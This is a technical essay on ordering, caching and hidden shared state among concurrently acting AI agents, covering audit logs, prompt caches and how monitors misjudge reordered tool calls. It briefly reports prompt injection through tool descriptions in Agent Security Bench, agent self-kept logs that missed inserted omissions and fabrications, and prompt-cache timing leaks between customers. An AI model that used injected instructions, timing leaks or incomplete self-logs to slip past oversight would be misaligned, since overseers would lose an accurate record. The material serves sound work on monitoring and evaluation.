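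Mansoor and colleagues wrapped each tool in code that checks whether an action has taken effect before retrying it. The wrapper also attaches an idempotency key, which lets a service recognise a repeated request. In 300 runs on simulated tools, they report far fewer duplicate actions than with plain retries, and about the same success rate. Because the team injected the faults, the runs don't show how often timeouts happen in practice.

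Mansoor and colleagues compute the key from the agent, the action, its contents and the block of time in which the request falls. The wrapper reuses the key for its own retries, but if the agent repeats the request in a later block, the key will be different and the service will treat the request as new.

### Agents on one machine

The examples so far assume that each call takes a fixed time, but agents that share a computer can slow one another down. *ToolSched* (Zou, Gu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two effects of a shortage. If commands need more memory than the machine has, some of them fail, so a memory shortage resembles a quota. If they need more processor or disk capacity than it has, they all continue but take longer.

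The team tested this with 75 command-line tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 on a machine with 4 GB of memory. They chose tasks that the language model had already completed, so that later failures could be attributed to the machine. When all the tasks ran at once without coordination, 11 failed. Reserving each task's peak demand in advance prevented the failures, but the tasks took 6,837 seconds. ToolSched, a program that decides when each command starts, completed all 75 in 3,254 seconds. Zou and colleagues have not yet published repeated runs, so the exact number of failures is uncertain.

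When memory runs out, the command that fails may not be the one that caused the shortage. ToolSched therefore divides each command's memory use above its declared amount by the command's running time, and stops the command with the highest result. Suppose two commands have each exceeded their declared amounts by 600 MB, one after 60 seconds and the other after 20. Their scores are 10 and 30, so ToolSched stops the newer one. If they had started in the opposite order, it would have stopped the other.

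If the stopped command isn't safe to repeat, ToolSched then restores the files in the agent's container (its isolated environment) before putting the command back in the queue. Otherwise, it requeues the command right away. The agent isn't notified and sees only a longer call.

Zou and colleagues argue that such delays, and even reordering commands, need not change an agent's behaviour. A language model's output depends only on its input, and a delayed command looks the same to the agent as a slow one. That is true, but a delay can change a command's result. The credential may expire while the command waits in the queue, or the command may print the time. Reordering commands from different agents is also safe only if they share no state that affects their results, and containers can share some files. All 75 tasks succeeded under ToolSched, so the delays caused no visible harm there, but these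 were separate benchmark tasks in separate containers.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured how much a machine's resources affect scores. The company ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings, with the same Claude model, software and tasks. The strictest setting stopped a container as soon as it exceeded the resources specified for its task. Compared with that setting, removing the limit reduced infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 0.5% and raised the success rate by 6 percentage points.

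Giving agents up to three times the specified resources mainly prevented crashes. It had no clear effect on scores, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. With more than three times the resources, agents could use methods that needed more memory. In one statistics task, some models began by installing a large collection of Python packages. Under tight limits, they ran out of memory before writing any of the solution, although a method that needed no packages would have worked.

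The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a software engineering benchmark, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic varied the resource limits in both experiments, so the results show how much scores depend on available resources but not how often one agent deprives another of them. Anthropic says the number of tasks running at once could also affect scores. It noticed that success rates varied with the time of day too, probably because its interface is slower when busy, but it hasn't measured this.

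Evaluators can partly protect an agent from delays that others cause. Besides the ordinary time limit, Inspect offers a working limit, which doesn't count time spent waiting for a model connection, for a free slot to run a command, or to retry after a rate-limit error. An agent with a 10-minute working limit could wait 15 minutes for a busy model and still have the full 10 minutes for its task.

Inspect's working-time limit excludes waiting, but it counts all the time a command runs, even if another agent's work has doubled that time. With some model providers, Inspect can't separate failed attempts from the successful request, so it counts both. It also misses some work, such as background processes. UK AISI therefore recommends setting an ordinary time limit as well, perhaps 30 minutes in this case, but a long enough wait will use that up. Neither limit stops a credential from expiring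 while the agent waits.

A longer deadline is a simpler remedy. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives agents eight hours for every task, and enough memory and processing power that these limits don't affect the final scores. Its maintainers report that frontier models now rarely or never run out of time, although Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes did. The calls still depend on the clock, but few runs come close enough to the deadline for the order of the calls to matter.

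### A read that changes the cache

A read can also be a write. Suppose a cache has room for two pages and holds p and q. When it needs space, it discards the least recently used page, which is currently p. Agent A reads p, and agent B reads r, which is not in the cache.

| | A first | B first |
|---|---|---|
| First read | the cache already has p | the cache fetches r and discards p |
| Second read | the cache fetches r and discards q | the cache fetches p again and discards q |
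| Pages at the end, least recently used first | p, r | r, p |

If A goes first, it gets its page immediately (a hit). If B goes first, A has to wait while the cache fetches p from its source (a miss). The cache ends up holding the same two pages either way, but the next new page will push out p if A went first and r if B did.

If p hasn't changed at its source, A receives the same content in either order. If p has changed since the cache copied it, A gets the old version if it goes first and the new version if it goes second. The cache then keeps whichever version A received, so the order may also affect what later readers get.

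The conflict test detects no conflict between these calls because A's declared footprint lists p, B's lists r, and both calls only read. Their order affects A's result only if the cache is full and p would be evicted next. If the cache had room for a third page, or if q had gone unused for longer than p, A would get the cached copy of p in either order. The two reads are therefore conditionally independent, and the condition depends on what every other user of the cache has recently read.

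### Old copies, missing results and delayed updates

Most caches also keep a copy only for a limited period, called the time-to-live. Suppose a cached price list expires in 30 seconds and the supplier has already changed a price. If B reads the list at once, it gets the old price. If A's 40-second call goes first, the copy expires during that call and B gets the new price. Here B gets the correct price by going second, whereas in the credential example it had to go first to succeed.

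An agent's context behaves like a cache with no expiry time. *Position* gives an example in which one agent writes code that uses a function while another agent renames the function, and the finished program fails. The conflict test can detect this ordinary race if the declarations are complete. An old copy is harder to detect when it comes from a cache between the agent and the file, because the agent may have read the file only a moment ago.

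A cache can also store an empty search result. Suppose a search tool caches empty results for 60 seconds. Agent A searches for a ticket called "disk full" and finds none. Agent B then creates one. Twenty seconds later, agent C runs the same search, gets the cached empty result and creates a duplicate. If B had created the ticket before A searched, both A and C would have found it.

Without a cache, the order of A's search and B's creation would affect only A's result. When A searches first, the cache also gives A's outdated empty result to C, even though C always searches after the ticket exists. The cache could discard the empty result whenever somebody creates a ticket, provided it can detect the creation. A cache in the agents' gateway wouldn't detect a ticket that a person creates on the tracker's website.

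Updates may take time to appear even without a cache. Many services keep several copies of their data and pass each change from one to another, so a read soon after a write may reach a copy that hasn't received the change yet. Mansoor and colleagues call this delayed visibility.

With delayed visibility, even a call unrelated to the data can affect what another call returns. Take the earlier example of three calls that send a message to the ops channel, create a billing ticket and list the billing tickets. Suppose the message takes four seconds to send, the other two calls are almost instant, and a new ticket takes two seconds to appear in lists.

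| Order | Does the list include the new ticket? |
|---|---|
| message, create ticket, list tickets | no |
| create ticket, message, list tickets | yes |
| create ticket, list tickets, message | no |

According to the declared footprints, these three orderings belong to one equivalence class. The message neither reads nor changes any tickets, but in the second ordering, sending it takes long enough for the new ticket to appear in the list. The lag before a ticket appears could also mislead a developer who ran only the creation and the list, back to back, in both orders. The list would omit the new ticket each time, so the two calls would seem to commute.

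An agent that checks its own work too soon may decide that a successful call failed, and repeat it. Mansoor and colleagues therefore let their checker return "unknown" as well as "true" or "false", and the wrapper doesn't repeat the action after an "unknown". This helps only if the checker has some sign that its information may be out of date. Otherwise it will return "false", and the wrapper will repeat the action.

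### Prompt caches

Companies that sell access to language models run a different kind of cache. A model has to process the whole prompt before it can reply, and an agent's prompt may include long instructions, tool descriptions and the conversation so far. If two prompts begin with the same text, the provider can store the results of processing that text and reuse them, so the second reply starts sooner and usually costs less.

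Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists the price of a million input tokens on Claude Opus 5 as $5 normally, $6.25 when the provider also stores them in the cache, and $0.50 when it reads them from the cache. Suppose two agents share 100,000 tokens of instructions. If one runs after the other, the first pays about $0.63 for those tokens and the second pays $0.05, for a total of about $0.68 whichever agent goes first. If they start at the same moment, both pay the higher price, because a stored entry becomes available only once the first reply has begun. The shared text then costs $1.25, nearly twice as much.

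An entry in Anthropic's cache lasts five minutes by default, and each use renews it for another five. Suppose one agent stores the instructions at 12:00 and another needs them at 12:08. The entry would have expired by then, but if a third agent uses it at 12:04, it lasts until 12:09. The third agent only reads the entry, but doing so changes the price of the second agent's request. Anthropic measures the five minutes from the start of a request, so a reply that takes four minutes leaves only one minute to start the next request.

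According to OpenAI, its newer models keep a cache entry for at least 30 minutes, and each use extends that time. But the entries are stored on individual machines, and above about 15 requests per minute the service may send some requests to other machines. A burst of requests from one agent could therefore cause another agent's request to go to a machine without the entry, even if the entry is only a few seconds old.

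Anthropic and OpenAI keep separate caches for separate organisations, but some providers have shared them between organisations. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. In the most demanding test, one account sent a prompt of random letters, and an account in another organisation then sent a prompt whose first 95% was the same. The team measured how long the second reply took to begin, and compared 250 of these times with 250 for entirely new prompts. They counted a difference as evidence of caching only if one that large would occur by chance less than once in a hundred million tests.

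Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight providers, and at seven of them customers in different organisations shared a cache. OpenAI was one of the seven, but the shared cache was for a model that turns text into numerical representations. Users of its chat model GPT-4o mini shared a cache only within their own organisation. At least five providers made changes after the researchers reported the problem.

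The test shows that the delay before one customer's reply can depend on whether a stranger's request came first. The content of the reply is the same, but a person who measures the delay can learn that somebody recently sent a particular text. This is the dependence through an observer described earlier.

A gateway can bring back cache sharing that a provider has removed. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found no sharing between accounts that contacted them directly. OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, normally sends its customers' requests under its own credentials, so they all seem to the provider to come from one organisation. Through OpenRouter, Fahey detected sharing between customers at all three providers, but it disappeared when customers supplied their own provider credentials.

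The evidence is stronger for some providers than for others. Groq reported cached text in every request where a cache shared between customers would produce it, and the delays at Fireworks differed clearly. At OpenAI, only 4.8% of requests used the other customer's cached text, well below the 50% threshold Fahey had set for detecting sharing from such reports. He still counts this as a detection because the prompts were random, so even a few matches indicate sharing.

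OpenAI now lets an application assign a separate cache key to each of its customers, so that one customer can't use cache hits to test what another has sent. But the application has to set these keys, and a tool author whose requests pass through a gateway may not know that other companies' agents use the same credentials.

### When a delay or a higher price changes the answer

A prompt cache shouldn't change what the model writes. Gu and colleagues explain that in the usual kind of language model, each token depends only on the text before it, so the stored results for a shared opening match what the model would recompute. Anthropic says that a reply is identical with or without caching. OpenAI also says that caching doesn't affect how its models generate text, but warns that identical requests may still produce different replies. Caching a page is equally harmless if the page hasn't changed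 at its source, because a cache miss only makes the agent wait.

The outcome can still change if the extra time or cost crosses a limit. Suppose an agent has 30 seconds left, and a request takes 20 seconds with a cache hit and 50 without one. The agent finishes only if an earlier request has filled the cache. Similarly, if a cap blocks any call that costs more than the remaining budget, an agent with $0.10 left can read the 100,000 tokens from Anthropic's cache for $0.05 but can't process them again for $0.63.

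A cache miss can also cause a request to be refused under a rate limit. Anthropic normally doesn't count cached tokens towards its limit, so an organisation with 40,000 tokens left can send the 100,000-token prompt only if most of it is in the cache. OpenAI counts cached tokens too, so a miss there makes the request slower and more expensive but doesn't use more of the rate limit.

A slowdown can also cause a conflict without a time limit, when the running time is itself the result. An agent trying to make a program faster will run it and measure how long it takes. If another agent is compiling software on the same machine, the measurement will be worse, and the first agent may discard a real improvement. ToolSched's distinction between failing and slowing down doesn't help here, because the slowdown changes the result.

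A small delay can also change which agent reaches another shared object first. In the earlier example of two tickets numbered from one sequence, a cache hit could start agent A's reply a second sooner, so that its ticket gets number 101 instead of 102, even though the cache doesn't change any agent's text.

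## Audit logs and outside observers

Companies keep audit logs so that somebody can later check who did what. If a company logs its agents' tool calls, every call adds an entry to the same log, even if the calls are otherwise unrelated. For example, agent A's message to the ops channel and agent B's billing ticket go to different services, but both add entries to the log. Both tools' declared footprints may omit these entries, because the framework writes them and the tools' developers may not know they exist.

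### Collections and sequences

Two log entries make their calls depend on each other only if someone reads the log with attention to order. An auditor who counts B's tickets treats the log as an unordered collection, which contains the same message and the same ticket whichever came first, so the two additions commute. They don't commute for an auditor who checks that ops heard about the incident before the billing department, because that auditor treats the log as a sequence.

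Numbering the log entries makes their contents depend on the order of the calls. Suppose the log has 40 entries. If the message goes first, it becomes entry 41 and the ticket becomes entry 42, and if the ticket goes first, the numbers are swapped. A reader who ignores the entries' positions will still see a difference between the two logs, unless they ignore the numbers too. Only those two entries differ, since the next call becomes entry 43 either way.

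### Hash chains

In many audit logs, each entry depends on the one before it, so that nobody can alter old entries unnoticed. These logs use a hash function, which turns any text into a short value of fixed length. With a good hash function, nobody can in practice find two texts that give the same value. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a design in which each entry stores a hash of its own event together with the previous entry's hash. The first entry uses the fixed word "GENESIS" in place of a previous hash. A program can recalculate the chain and report the first entry that doesn't match.

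A toy hash function shows what happens when two entries swap order. It multiplies the previous hash by 3, adds a code for the event, and keeps the last two digits. The starting value is 7, and the codes are 5 for A's message, 8 for B's ticket and 2 for a later call that lists the tickets.

| Entry | Message first | Ticket first |
|---|---|---|
| First | message: 3 × 7 + 5 = 26 | ticket: 3 × 7 + 8 = 29 |
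| Second | ticket: 3 × 26 + 8 = 86 | message: 3 × 29 + 5 = 92 |
| Third | list: 3 × 86 + 2 = 260, so 60 | list: 3 × 92 + 2 = 278, so 78 |

The third event is identical in both columns, but its hash differs, and so will the hash of every later entry in the chain. In a numbered log, the same swap affects only two entries.

*aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' actions from a separate machine, adds a row to a single chain for every decision about a tool call. Each row's hash covers the previous hash, a sequence number and the row's contents. If the chain counts as part of the system's state, reversing the order of any two calls changes the resulting state, so no two calls are independent and every equivalence class contains only one ordering. The six orderings of the message, ticket and list calls, which formed two classes under the calls' declared footprints, now form six, and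 a reordering test has no swaps left to try.

Counting the chain as state is therefore accurate but unhelpful, as with quota counters and clocks. The usual solution is to leave the log's order out of the comparison, as *DissProve* does with its message history. This works only while no tool can read the log's order, numbers or hashes. Even then, it may mislead a person who reads the log to check whether the agents followed a rule about order.

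A log can also record which parts of its order are accidental. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder that puts concurrent calls in one sequence by passing them through a single writer. Each entry has a counter and may have a tag for its group of concurrent calls, so a reader can distinguish the order in which the recorder observed events from the order of cause and effect. When one agent delegates work to another, the second agent's entry can include the hash of the first agent's request. These fields can help someone build a reordering test, but concurrent calls don't always commute. If two agents overwrite the same setting at the same moment, their calls would belong to one group, but the final value would still depend on which agent wrote last.

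A log of this kind also makes reordering tests harder to run, because its designers regard reordering as an attack. In tests on synthetic workloads, Bindschaedler and colleagues detected every edited, deleted or reordered entry, with no false alarms. If a tester swapped two entries and left the old hashes in place, a monitor that checks the hashes would correctly flag the log as altered. To avoid this, the tester has to recalculate the chain or remove the hashes from both versions of the log.

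### What an entry's position shows

A hash chain protects the order in which entries reached the logger, which may differ from the order in which the calls took effect. Suppose A's message appears in the ops channel at 10:00:01, but its record takes five seconds to reach the logger. B's ticket appears at 10:00:03, and its record arrives one second later. The log lists the ticket first, and the chain passes every check because nobody has altered it. Moving the late record to its proper place would change all the hashes after it.

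CloudTrail, Amazon's service for recording activity in a cloud account, doesn't list events in any specific order in its log files, according to AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events*. AWS's *CloudTrail log file examples* adds that a file delivered at a given time can contain records from any earlier point. An investigator who finds no record of an approval therefore can't tell at first whether the record is missing or late.

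Sorting the entries by timestamp helps only as far as the clocks agree. *SoK* (2026), a paper on how intrusion detection systems use time, cites a 2007 study of about 8,000 web servers in which only about 74% had clocks within ten seconds of a reference clock. Clocks may well be more accurate now, but the clocks of two services run by different companies can still differ by more than the time between two tool calls.

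*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for systems of agents, recommends treating a timestamp t as an interval from t − ε to t + ε, where ε is the largest likely error. Timestamps then show that x came before y only if

t(x) + ε(x) < t(y) − ε(y).

If both clocks may be wrong by two seconds, timestamps of 10:00:01 and 10:00:04 don't show which event came first, because the first could have happened as late as 10:00:03 and the second as early as 10:00:02. Unless the timestamps are more than four seconds apart, the investigator needs other evidence of the order, such as a message from one agent to the other. The same paper describes a policy check that carries a later timestamp than the action that relied on it. A monitor that trusted those timestamps would wrongly report the action as unauthorised.

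Software that merges several logs may also have to put some events in an arbitrary order. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) describes merging logs from a computer's processor cores by timestamp, and by core number when the timestamps are equal. The paper notes that ordering by core number doesn't imply that one event caused the other. But in the merged list, this order looks the same as one based on measured times.

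Missing records are harder to notice than late ones. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment on the log that an agent's software keeps about itself, in which experimenters inserted 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. A hash chain covers only the entries it receives, so if the software never records an approval, the chain links the events before and after it and remains intact. Bindschaedler and colleagues accordingly state that their recorder does not try to guarantee completeness.

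Jarmak (2026) argues in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that once a run involves more than one process, adjacent transcript entries are weak evidence of causal order. Readers can misinterpret even a complete transcript because it shows different kinds of event as similar-looking text. The agent's request, the change in the outside service and the saving of the result may appear as adjacent messages, although different components produce them and each can fail separately.

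In Jarmak's example, an agent decides at step 17 to create a support ticket. Its software records the request as sent, and the ticket service creates ticket 8421, but the process running the agent stops before saving the result. A transcript rebuilt after the restart may omit the call or show a request without an answer. A reader could easily conclude that no ticket exists.

Two tool calls can be sent in one order but take effect or have their results saved in another. For example, call A may be sent first, call B's ticket may appear before A's message, and A's result may be saved first. A transcript with one line per call can show only one of these orders. Jarmak recommends recording the stages as separate events, each linked to the step that caused it. Jarmak acknowledges that no controlled study compares such records with plain transcripts, so the case for them is an argument about which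 questions they could help an investigator answer.

### Observers who need no log

People and programs that receive the effects of two calls can learn directly which call came first. A customer may get emails from two of a company's agents. A program may subscribe to notifications from both the chat service and the ticket tracker. Traders watch prices and news, and a regulator can ask several companies for their records and compare them. A footprint has no way to list these observers, and the tool's author may not know who they are.

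Two observers may also receive the same pair of events in opposite orders. Suppose finance's program receives A's message before B's ticket and records that the incident caused the billing problem. Support's program receives the ticket first and records that the billing problem came before the incident. *Light Cone Consistency* (2026) analyses this kind of contradiction in distributed systems. Once both observers have permanently saved work that relies on the order they saw, no single order of events can account for both. A check for effects that come before their causes will not detect the problem, because neither the message nor the ticket caused the other. Detecting it requires checking directly whether all the observers agreed on one order.

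### An announcement and a trade

The argument from separate footprints is hardest to defend when the calls commute but their order is still the most important fact about them. Suppose a firm has won a large contract. One of its agents calls `publish(page=contract_news)` to announce the contract on the firm's website. Another calls `buy_shares(number=1000)` to buy back the firm's own shares at a fixed price of €20. The publishing tool writes to the website and the trading tool to the firm's brokerage account, so their footprints don't overlap.

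Assume that the records contain no times. In either order, the website ends up with the same page, the firm has paid €20,000 for 1,000 shares, and both calls return "done". By the definition used so far, the calls commute. But the people who sold those shares could have known about the contract in one order and not in the other. If the firm has a policy against trading in its shares before important news is public, one order complies and the other breaks it. (Whether the trade is also illegal depends on the applicable law and on what the firm knew, which the example leaves open.)

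In a real market the price would probably rise after the announcement, so the buying agent would pay more if it went second. The order of the calls would then affect their results. Fixing the price removes that effect, so the order matters only to outside observers.

Real records contain times, so the final states do differ if times count as state. But counting them would leave the developer with almost no independent calls, much as the hash chain did. The developer wants times to count for this pair but not for the ops message and the billing ticket, and can't distinguish the two cases by their footprints because the difference comes from a rule about trading.

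The firm could build the rule into the trading tool by having it check for the announcement and block the trade until the announcement is public. The trading call would then read the page that the other call writes, and the conflict test would find the overlap if the tool's author declared the read. This changes the tool's behavior as well as its declaration, because the order of the calls now affects whether the trade goes through.

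The firm must also decide what "public" means. The `publish` call may return as soon as the website accepts the page, while visitors get an old copy from a cache for another minute. A trade made ten seconds after the call returned would then appear after the publication in the log, even though no one outside the firm could read the news yet. To enforce the rule properly, the tool would have to check what visitors get.

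### Real-time order

One operation precedes another in real time if it finishes before the other starts. Operations that overlap have no real-time order. Happened-before can leave two operations unordered even when they have a real-time order. If the announcement finishes an hour before the trade begins but no message passes between them, only physical time can order them, as with the two bookings in Baquero's example.

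Databases differ in whether they preserve real-time order. A serializable database produces an outcome that its transactions could have produced by running one at a time in some order. That order needn't match real time. Jepsen, an organisation that tests distributed databases, notes that it needn't even match the order in which a single process issued its transactions. Under strict serializability, also called strong serializability (Jepsen, *Strong Serializability*), a transaction that completes before another begins must appear to come first. Linearizability applies the same rule to single operations on one object.

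Suppose the firm keeps its announcements and trades in one database. The announcement finishes at 10:00, and the trade runs from 10:05 to 10:06. At 10:07 a compliance program looks for both records and finds the trade but no announcement. A serializable database may allow this because the result is consistent with the order "trade, check, announcement", but a strictly serializable database must not, because the announcement finished before the check began.

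The arrows that showed the conflict between the two Kubernetes agents can also show the difference here. The check found no announcement, so an arrow runs from the check to the announcement. Jepsen's *Real Time* explains that strict serializability also counts arrows from each transaction to those that start after it has finished. The check started after the announcement had finished, so another arrow runs from the announcement to the check. Together the two arrows form a cycle, which strict serializability forbids.

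Lyu and colleagues judge parallel runs of agents by a serial standard that also ignores real-time order. Both "announcement, trade" and "trade, announcement" meet it, whichever happened first. The standard suits their purpose, which is to prevent agents from corrupting each other's work, but a monitor that treated the serial order as a history of events could be wrong about whether the trade came before the announcement. Sequential consistency is another model without real-time guarantees, and Jepsen advises choosing a stronger one if processes tell each other about events through a side channel.

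A strictly serializable database can't establish whether the announcement or the trade came first if the website and the brokerage are separate systems. The firm may have only a transcript from each agent. Almeida (2024), in *A Framework for Consistency Models in Distributed Systems*, explains that most traditional models work with this kind of record, which gives the order of operations within each process but not between processes. The publishing agent's transcript contains the announcement and the trading agent's contains the trade, so the transcripts are consistent with either order. Somebody has to add timestamps to determine which came first.

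### Timestamps at the edges of an operation

Even good timestamps can't always show whether one operation finished before another began. *On the Limits of Causal Observation in Shared-Memory Systems* (Rodríguez, Castañeda and Piña, 2026) proves this for processes that communicate through shared memory and may run at any relative speed. An operation starts when its caller hands over control and ends when the caller gets control back. Neither moment is a step in shared memory, so a monitor can't record it and can only record a step of its own a little before or after.

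A monitor is sound if every precedence it reports is real, and complete if it reports every real precedence. A monitor that stamps each operation before it starts and after it ends is sound but not complete. One that stamps each operation after it starts and before it ends is complete but not sound. If both stamps come before the boundaries they mark, or both come after, the monitor is neither sound nor complete.

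An invented example with the announcement and the trade shows both kinds of error. The monitor reports that the announcement came first if its end timestamp is earlier than the trade's start timestamp. All times are in seconds.

| | Outside stamps | Inside stamps |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement runs | 1.0 to 2.0 | 1.0 to 2.0 |
| Trade runs | 2.1 to 3.0 | 1.9 to 3.0 |
| Stamp for the announcement's end | 2.3 | 1.7 |
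| Stamp for the trade's start | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Monitor reports that the announcement came first | no | yes |
| What happened | the announcement came first | they overlapped |

The theorem is that no monitor can be both sound and complete, even with an ideal log, which records the monitor's own steps in their true order. The proof uses the gap between the monitor's last step before the announcement ends and its first step afterwards, and a similar gap around the start of the trade. Because nothing limits the processes' relative speeds, the two gaps can overlap. Within the overlap, the announcement may end just before or just after the trade starts, and the monitor's log is the same in both cases. The monitor must therefore give the same answer in both, so it is wrong in one of them.

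The firm can still choose which mistake to risk. If the announcement comes first in the outside stamps, the trade definitely started after the announcement finished, and the firm can clear the trading agent. If the announcement does not come first in the inside stamps, the trade definitely started too early. An auditor with both sets of stamps could therefore answer "yes", "no" or "too close to tell" and never be wrong. The theorem rules out only a monitor that always gives a correct yes or no.

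Rodríguez and colleagues also show that correct answers about pairs of operations may not fit together into one log. One of their monitors collects each process's records in turn, so different operations may get different views of what has finished. Every precedence it reports is real. But in an example with four operations, it reports that A preceded B and C preceded D, and that C did not precede B and A did not precede D. No single list of starts and ends can match all four answers, because A's end would have to come before B's start, B's start before C's end, C's end before D's start, and D's start before A's end.

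The proof assumes that a process can pause for any length of time. If the firm knows that its stamps are always within a second of the true start or end, and the trade starts an hour after the announcement, the problem does not arise. Rodríguez and colleagues suggest that the same trade-off explains errors in distributed tracing, in which software records when calls between services start and end, but their theorem covers only shared memory. Nobody seems to have measured how often agents' calls are close enough together to cause the problem.

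### Holding effects back until commit

A developer can control when outsiders see an agent's actions instead of working out afterwards what they saw. Atomix does this for actions that nobody can undo. Mohammadi and colleagues give the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then sends a confirmation email. Atomix makes the bookings immediately because it can cancel them. It holds the email, reports to the agent that it is queued, and sends it only when the transaction commits. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other bookings and discards the email.

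Atomix distinguishes between provider visibility and Atomix-mediated visibility. The hotel, and anyone else outside Atomix, can see the booking as soon as the agent makes it. Another agent that works on the same booking through Atomix can't commit its own transaction until the first has settled, and has to start again if what it read has changed. These rules protect other agents using Atomix from building on a booking that may disappear, but they don't protect outsiders. If the booking took the last room for ten minutes, a guest who looked during that time will have gone elsewhere, and cancelling the booking won't bring the guest back. Nobody can see a held effect, such as the email, before the commit.

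Mohammadi and colleagues tested whether each method held back emails that should never be sent. They used 500 such emails, 100 for each of five reasons, such as a failed tool, an outdated read or a timeout. They also tested 500 valid emails, and every method delivered all of them.

| Method | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No transactions | 500 |
| Undo completed actions after a failure | 400 |
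| Restore a saved state and try again | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email tool wrongly classified | 300 |

Two other methods that held the email also sent no invalid ones, so the benefit comes from holding back the effect, which isn't unique to Atomix. The main advantage its developers claim is that each tool needs less code. The last row shows that the protection, like the conflict test, depends on a declaration. If an adapter's author puts an irreversible action in the wrong class, Atomix doesn't hold it.

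Holding effects back prevents outsiders from seeing messages that should never have existed, but it doesn't put valid messages in the right order. Atomix orders transactions only if they share a resource. The announcement and the trade share none, so they could commit in either order. The firm could add an invented resource called "disclosure" to both adapters and place the announcement earlier in Atomix's sequence. It could also use Atomix's pre-commit check to block the trade until the news is public. Putting both calls in one transaction wouldn't make them simultaneous, because Atomix releases irreversible effects one at a time. If the first goes out and the second keeps failing, Atomix can only report that the transaction is half done.

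Holding effects until commit can reverse the order in which outsiders see them. Suppose the company treats messages to the ops channel as irreversible and tickets as reversible. Agent A posts its message at 10:00:00 and is told that it is queued. Agent B creates its ticket at 10:00:05, and the billing department can read it immediately. A's transaction commits at 10:00:20, and the message appears only then. A log of calls lists the message first, so anyone monitoring that log would conclude that ops heard about the incident before billing, although billing could read the ticket 15 seconds before the message appeared.

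## What a monitor gets wrong when it treats dependent calls as independent

Suppose a developer's independence relation wrongly lists one pair of calls as independent when they share hidden state. A tester uses the relation to decide which logs should get the same verdict. A developer may also use it to sort logs before the monitor reads them, or to merge several agents' logs into one. The wrong entry causes a different error in each case. The transcripts below are constructed.

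### A test that penalises a correct verdict

The tracker numbers all tickets from one global sequence and returns only "done". The next number is 101. Agent A creates a ticket about a full disk, and agent B creates one about a missing invoice. After an engineer fixes the disk, A calls `close_ticket(102)`.

| Step | First log | Second log |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B: `create_ticket(project=billing)`, done | A: `create_ticket(project=ops)`, done |
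| 2 | A: `create_ticket(project=ops)`, done | B: `create_ticket(project=billing)`, done |
| 3 | A: `close_ticket(102)`, done | A: `close_ticket(102)`, done |
| Ticket that A closed (not in the log) | "disk full" | "invoice missing" |

A monitor that accounts for how the tracker numbers tickets correctly approves the first log and flags the second, in which A closed a complaint that nobody had dealt with. But the independence relation lists the two ticket creations as independent, so the reordering test counts the differing verdicts as a defect, and it would pass a monitor that wrongly approved both logs.

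These mistakes can affect which monitor a developer chooses. If 5 of 100 swaps involve a hidden dependence that should change the verdict, a perfect monitor scores 95, while a monitor that ignores order scores 100.

### A log of something that never happened

Instead of testing the monitor on several orders, a developer might give it every log in one standard order. Suppose a program sorts independent calls alphabetically by tool name. The agents share an integration account with 10 units left. A's message uses 6 and B's ticket uses 7, so only the first call succeeds. The actual log is:

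1. A: `post_message(channel=ops)`, done
2. B: `create_ticket(project=billing)`, refused, limit reached

Sorting puts the refused ticket first and the successful message second. But 10 units were left, so a ticket that went first would have succeeded. The sorted log would be possible only if exactly 6 units had been left. A monitor that tried to explain the refusal from this log would either infer the wrong allowance or look for a fault in B's request.

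A tester who reorders the lines of a log to create a second version makes the same mistake. Rerunning the calls in the new order would give a real history, but the results would change. The ticket would succeed and the message would fail.

The debugging tool in *Repair or Resample?* avoids this by keeping the recorded order instead of computing a new one from the known dependencies. If the quota were missing from those dependencies, the sorted log above would satisfy all of them.

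A standard order can also bias a language model even when the items are interchangeable. Bounite and Iklassov sorted the tools offered to agents in Agent Security Bench, a set of tests in which one tool's description contains an attacker's instructions. Alphabetical order raised the attack success rate by 6.5 to 18.8 percentage points for three of seven agents, compared with reverse alphabetical order. The attackers' tool names begin with capital letters, which sort first, and some models are more likely to choose the first tool in a list.

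That experiment sorted available tools rather than logged calls, but the gatekeeper models that judged proposed calls showed a similar problem. For 2–48% of proposals, depending on the model, the decision under one fixed order of the evidence differed from the decision most other orders produced. Sorting makes a monitor consistent, but it may fix an order that leads to a different decision than most other orders would.

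### Blame for what another agent used

Suppose the monitor reads only B's log:

1. B: `create_ticket(project=billing)`, refused, limit reached
2. B: `create_ticket(project=billing)`, refused, limit reached
3. B reports that it could not create the ticket

A's message had used the units that B's ticket needed, but the message appears only in A's log. The monitor may conclude that B exhausted its allowance or gave up too soon. If B's ticket had gone first, A's message would have been refused instead, and the monitor might have blamed A.

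A complete log isn't enough to determine which agent is to blame for an overspend. Suppose a $10 cap lets a call through whenever any budget remains, and agent A spends $6 while agent B spends $7. The total reaches $13 in either order, and the second call is the one that exceeds the cap. A monitor that blames the agent whose call exceeds the cap will blame B if A went first and A if B went first, although each agent spent the same amount in both cases.

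Some diagnostic methods trace a failed run to a single step. *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) defines the critical failure as the first one from which a run does not recover. A language model selects that step and assigns it one of nine categories, or answers "inconclusive". "System failure" covers connectivity problems, and "guardrails triggered" covers blocks by safety policies or external access restrictions. A quota refusal might fit the second, but neither category identifies the agent that used up the quota.

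*AgentProcessBench* (2026) instructs a model that grades agents' steps to rate a reasonable call as neutral if it fails for an external reason, such as a timeout. B's first refused call should be rated neutral, provided the grader can tell that the cause was external. But the same instructions classify repeating a failed action without a meaningful change in strategy as harmful, so B's second attempt could count against it even if the service had returned an instruction to wait and retry.

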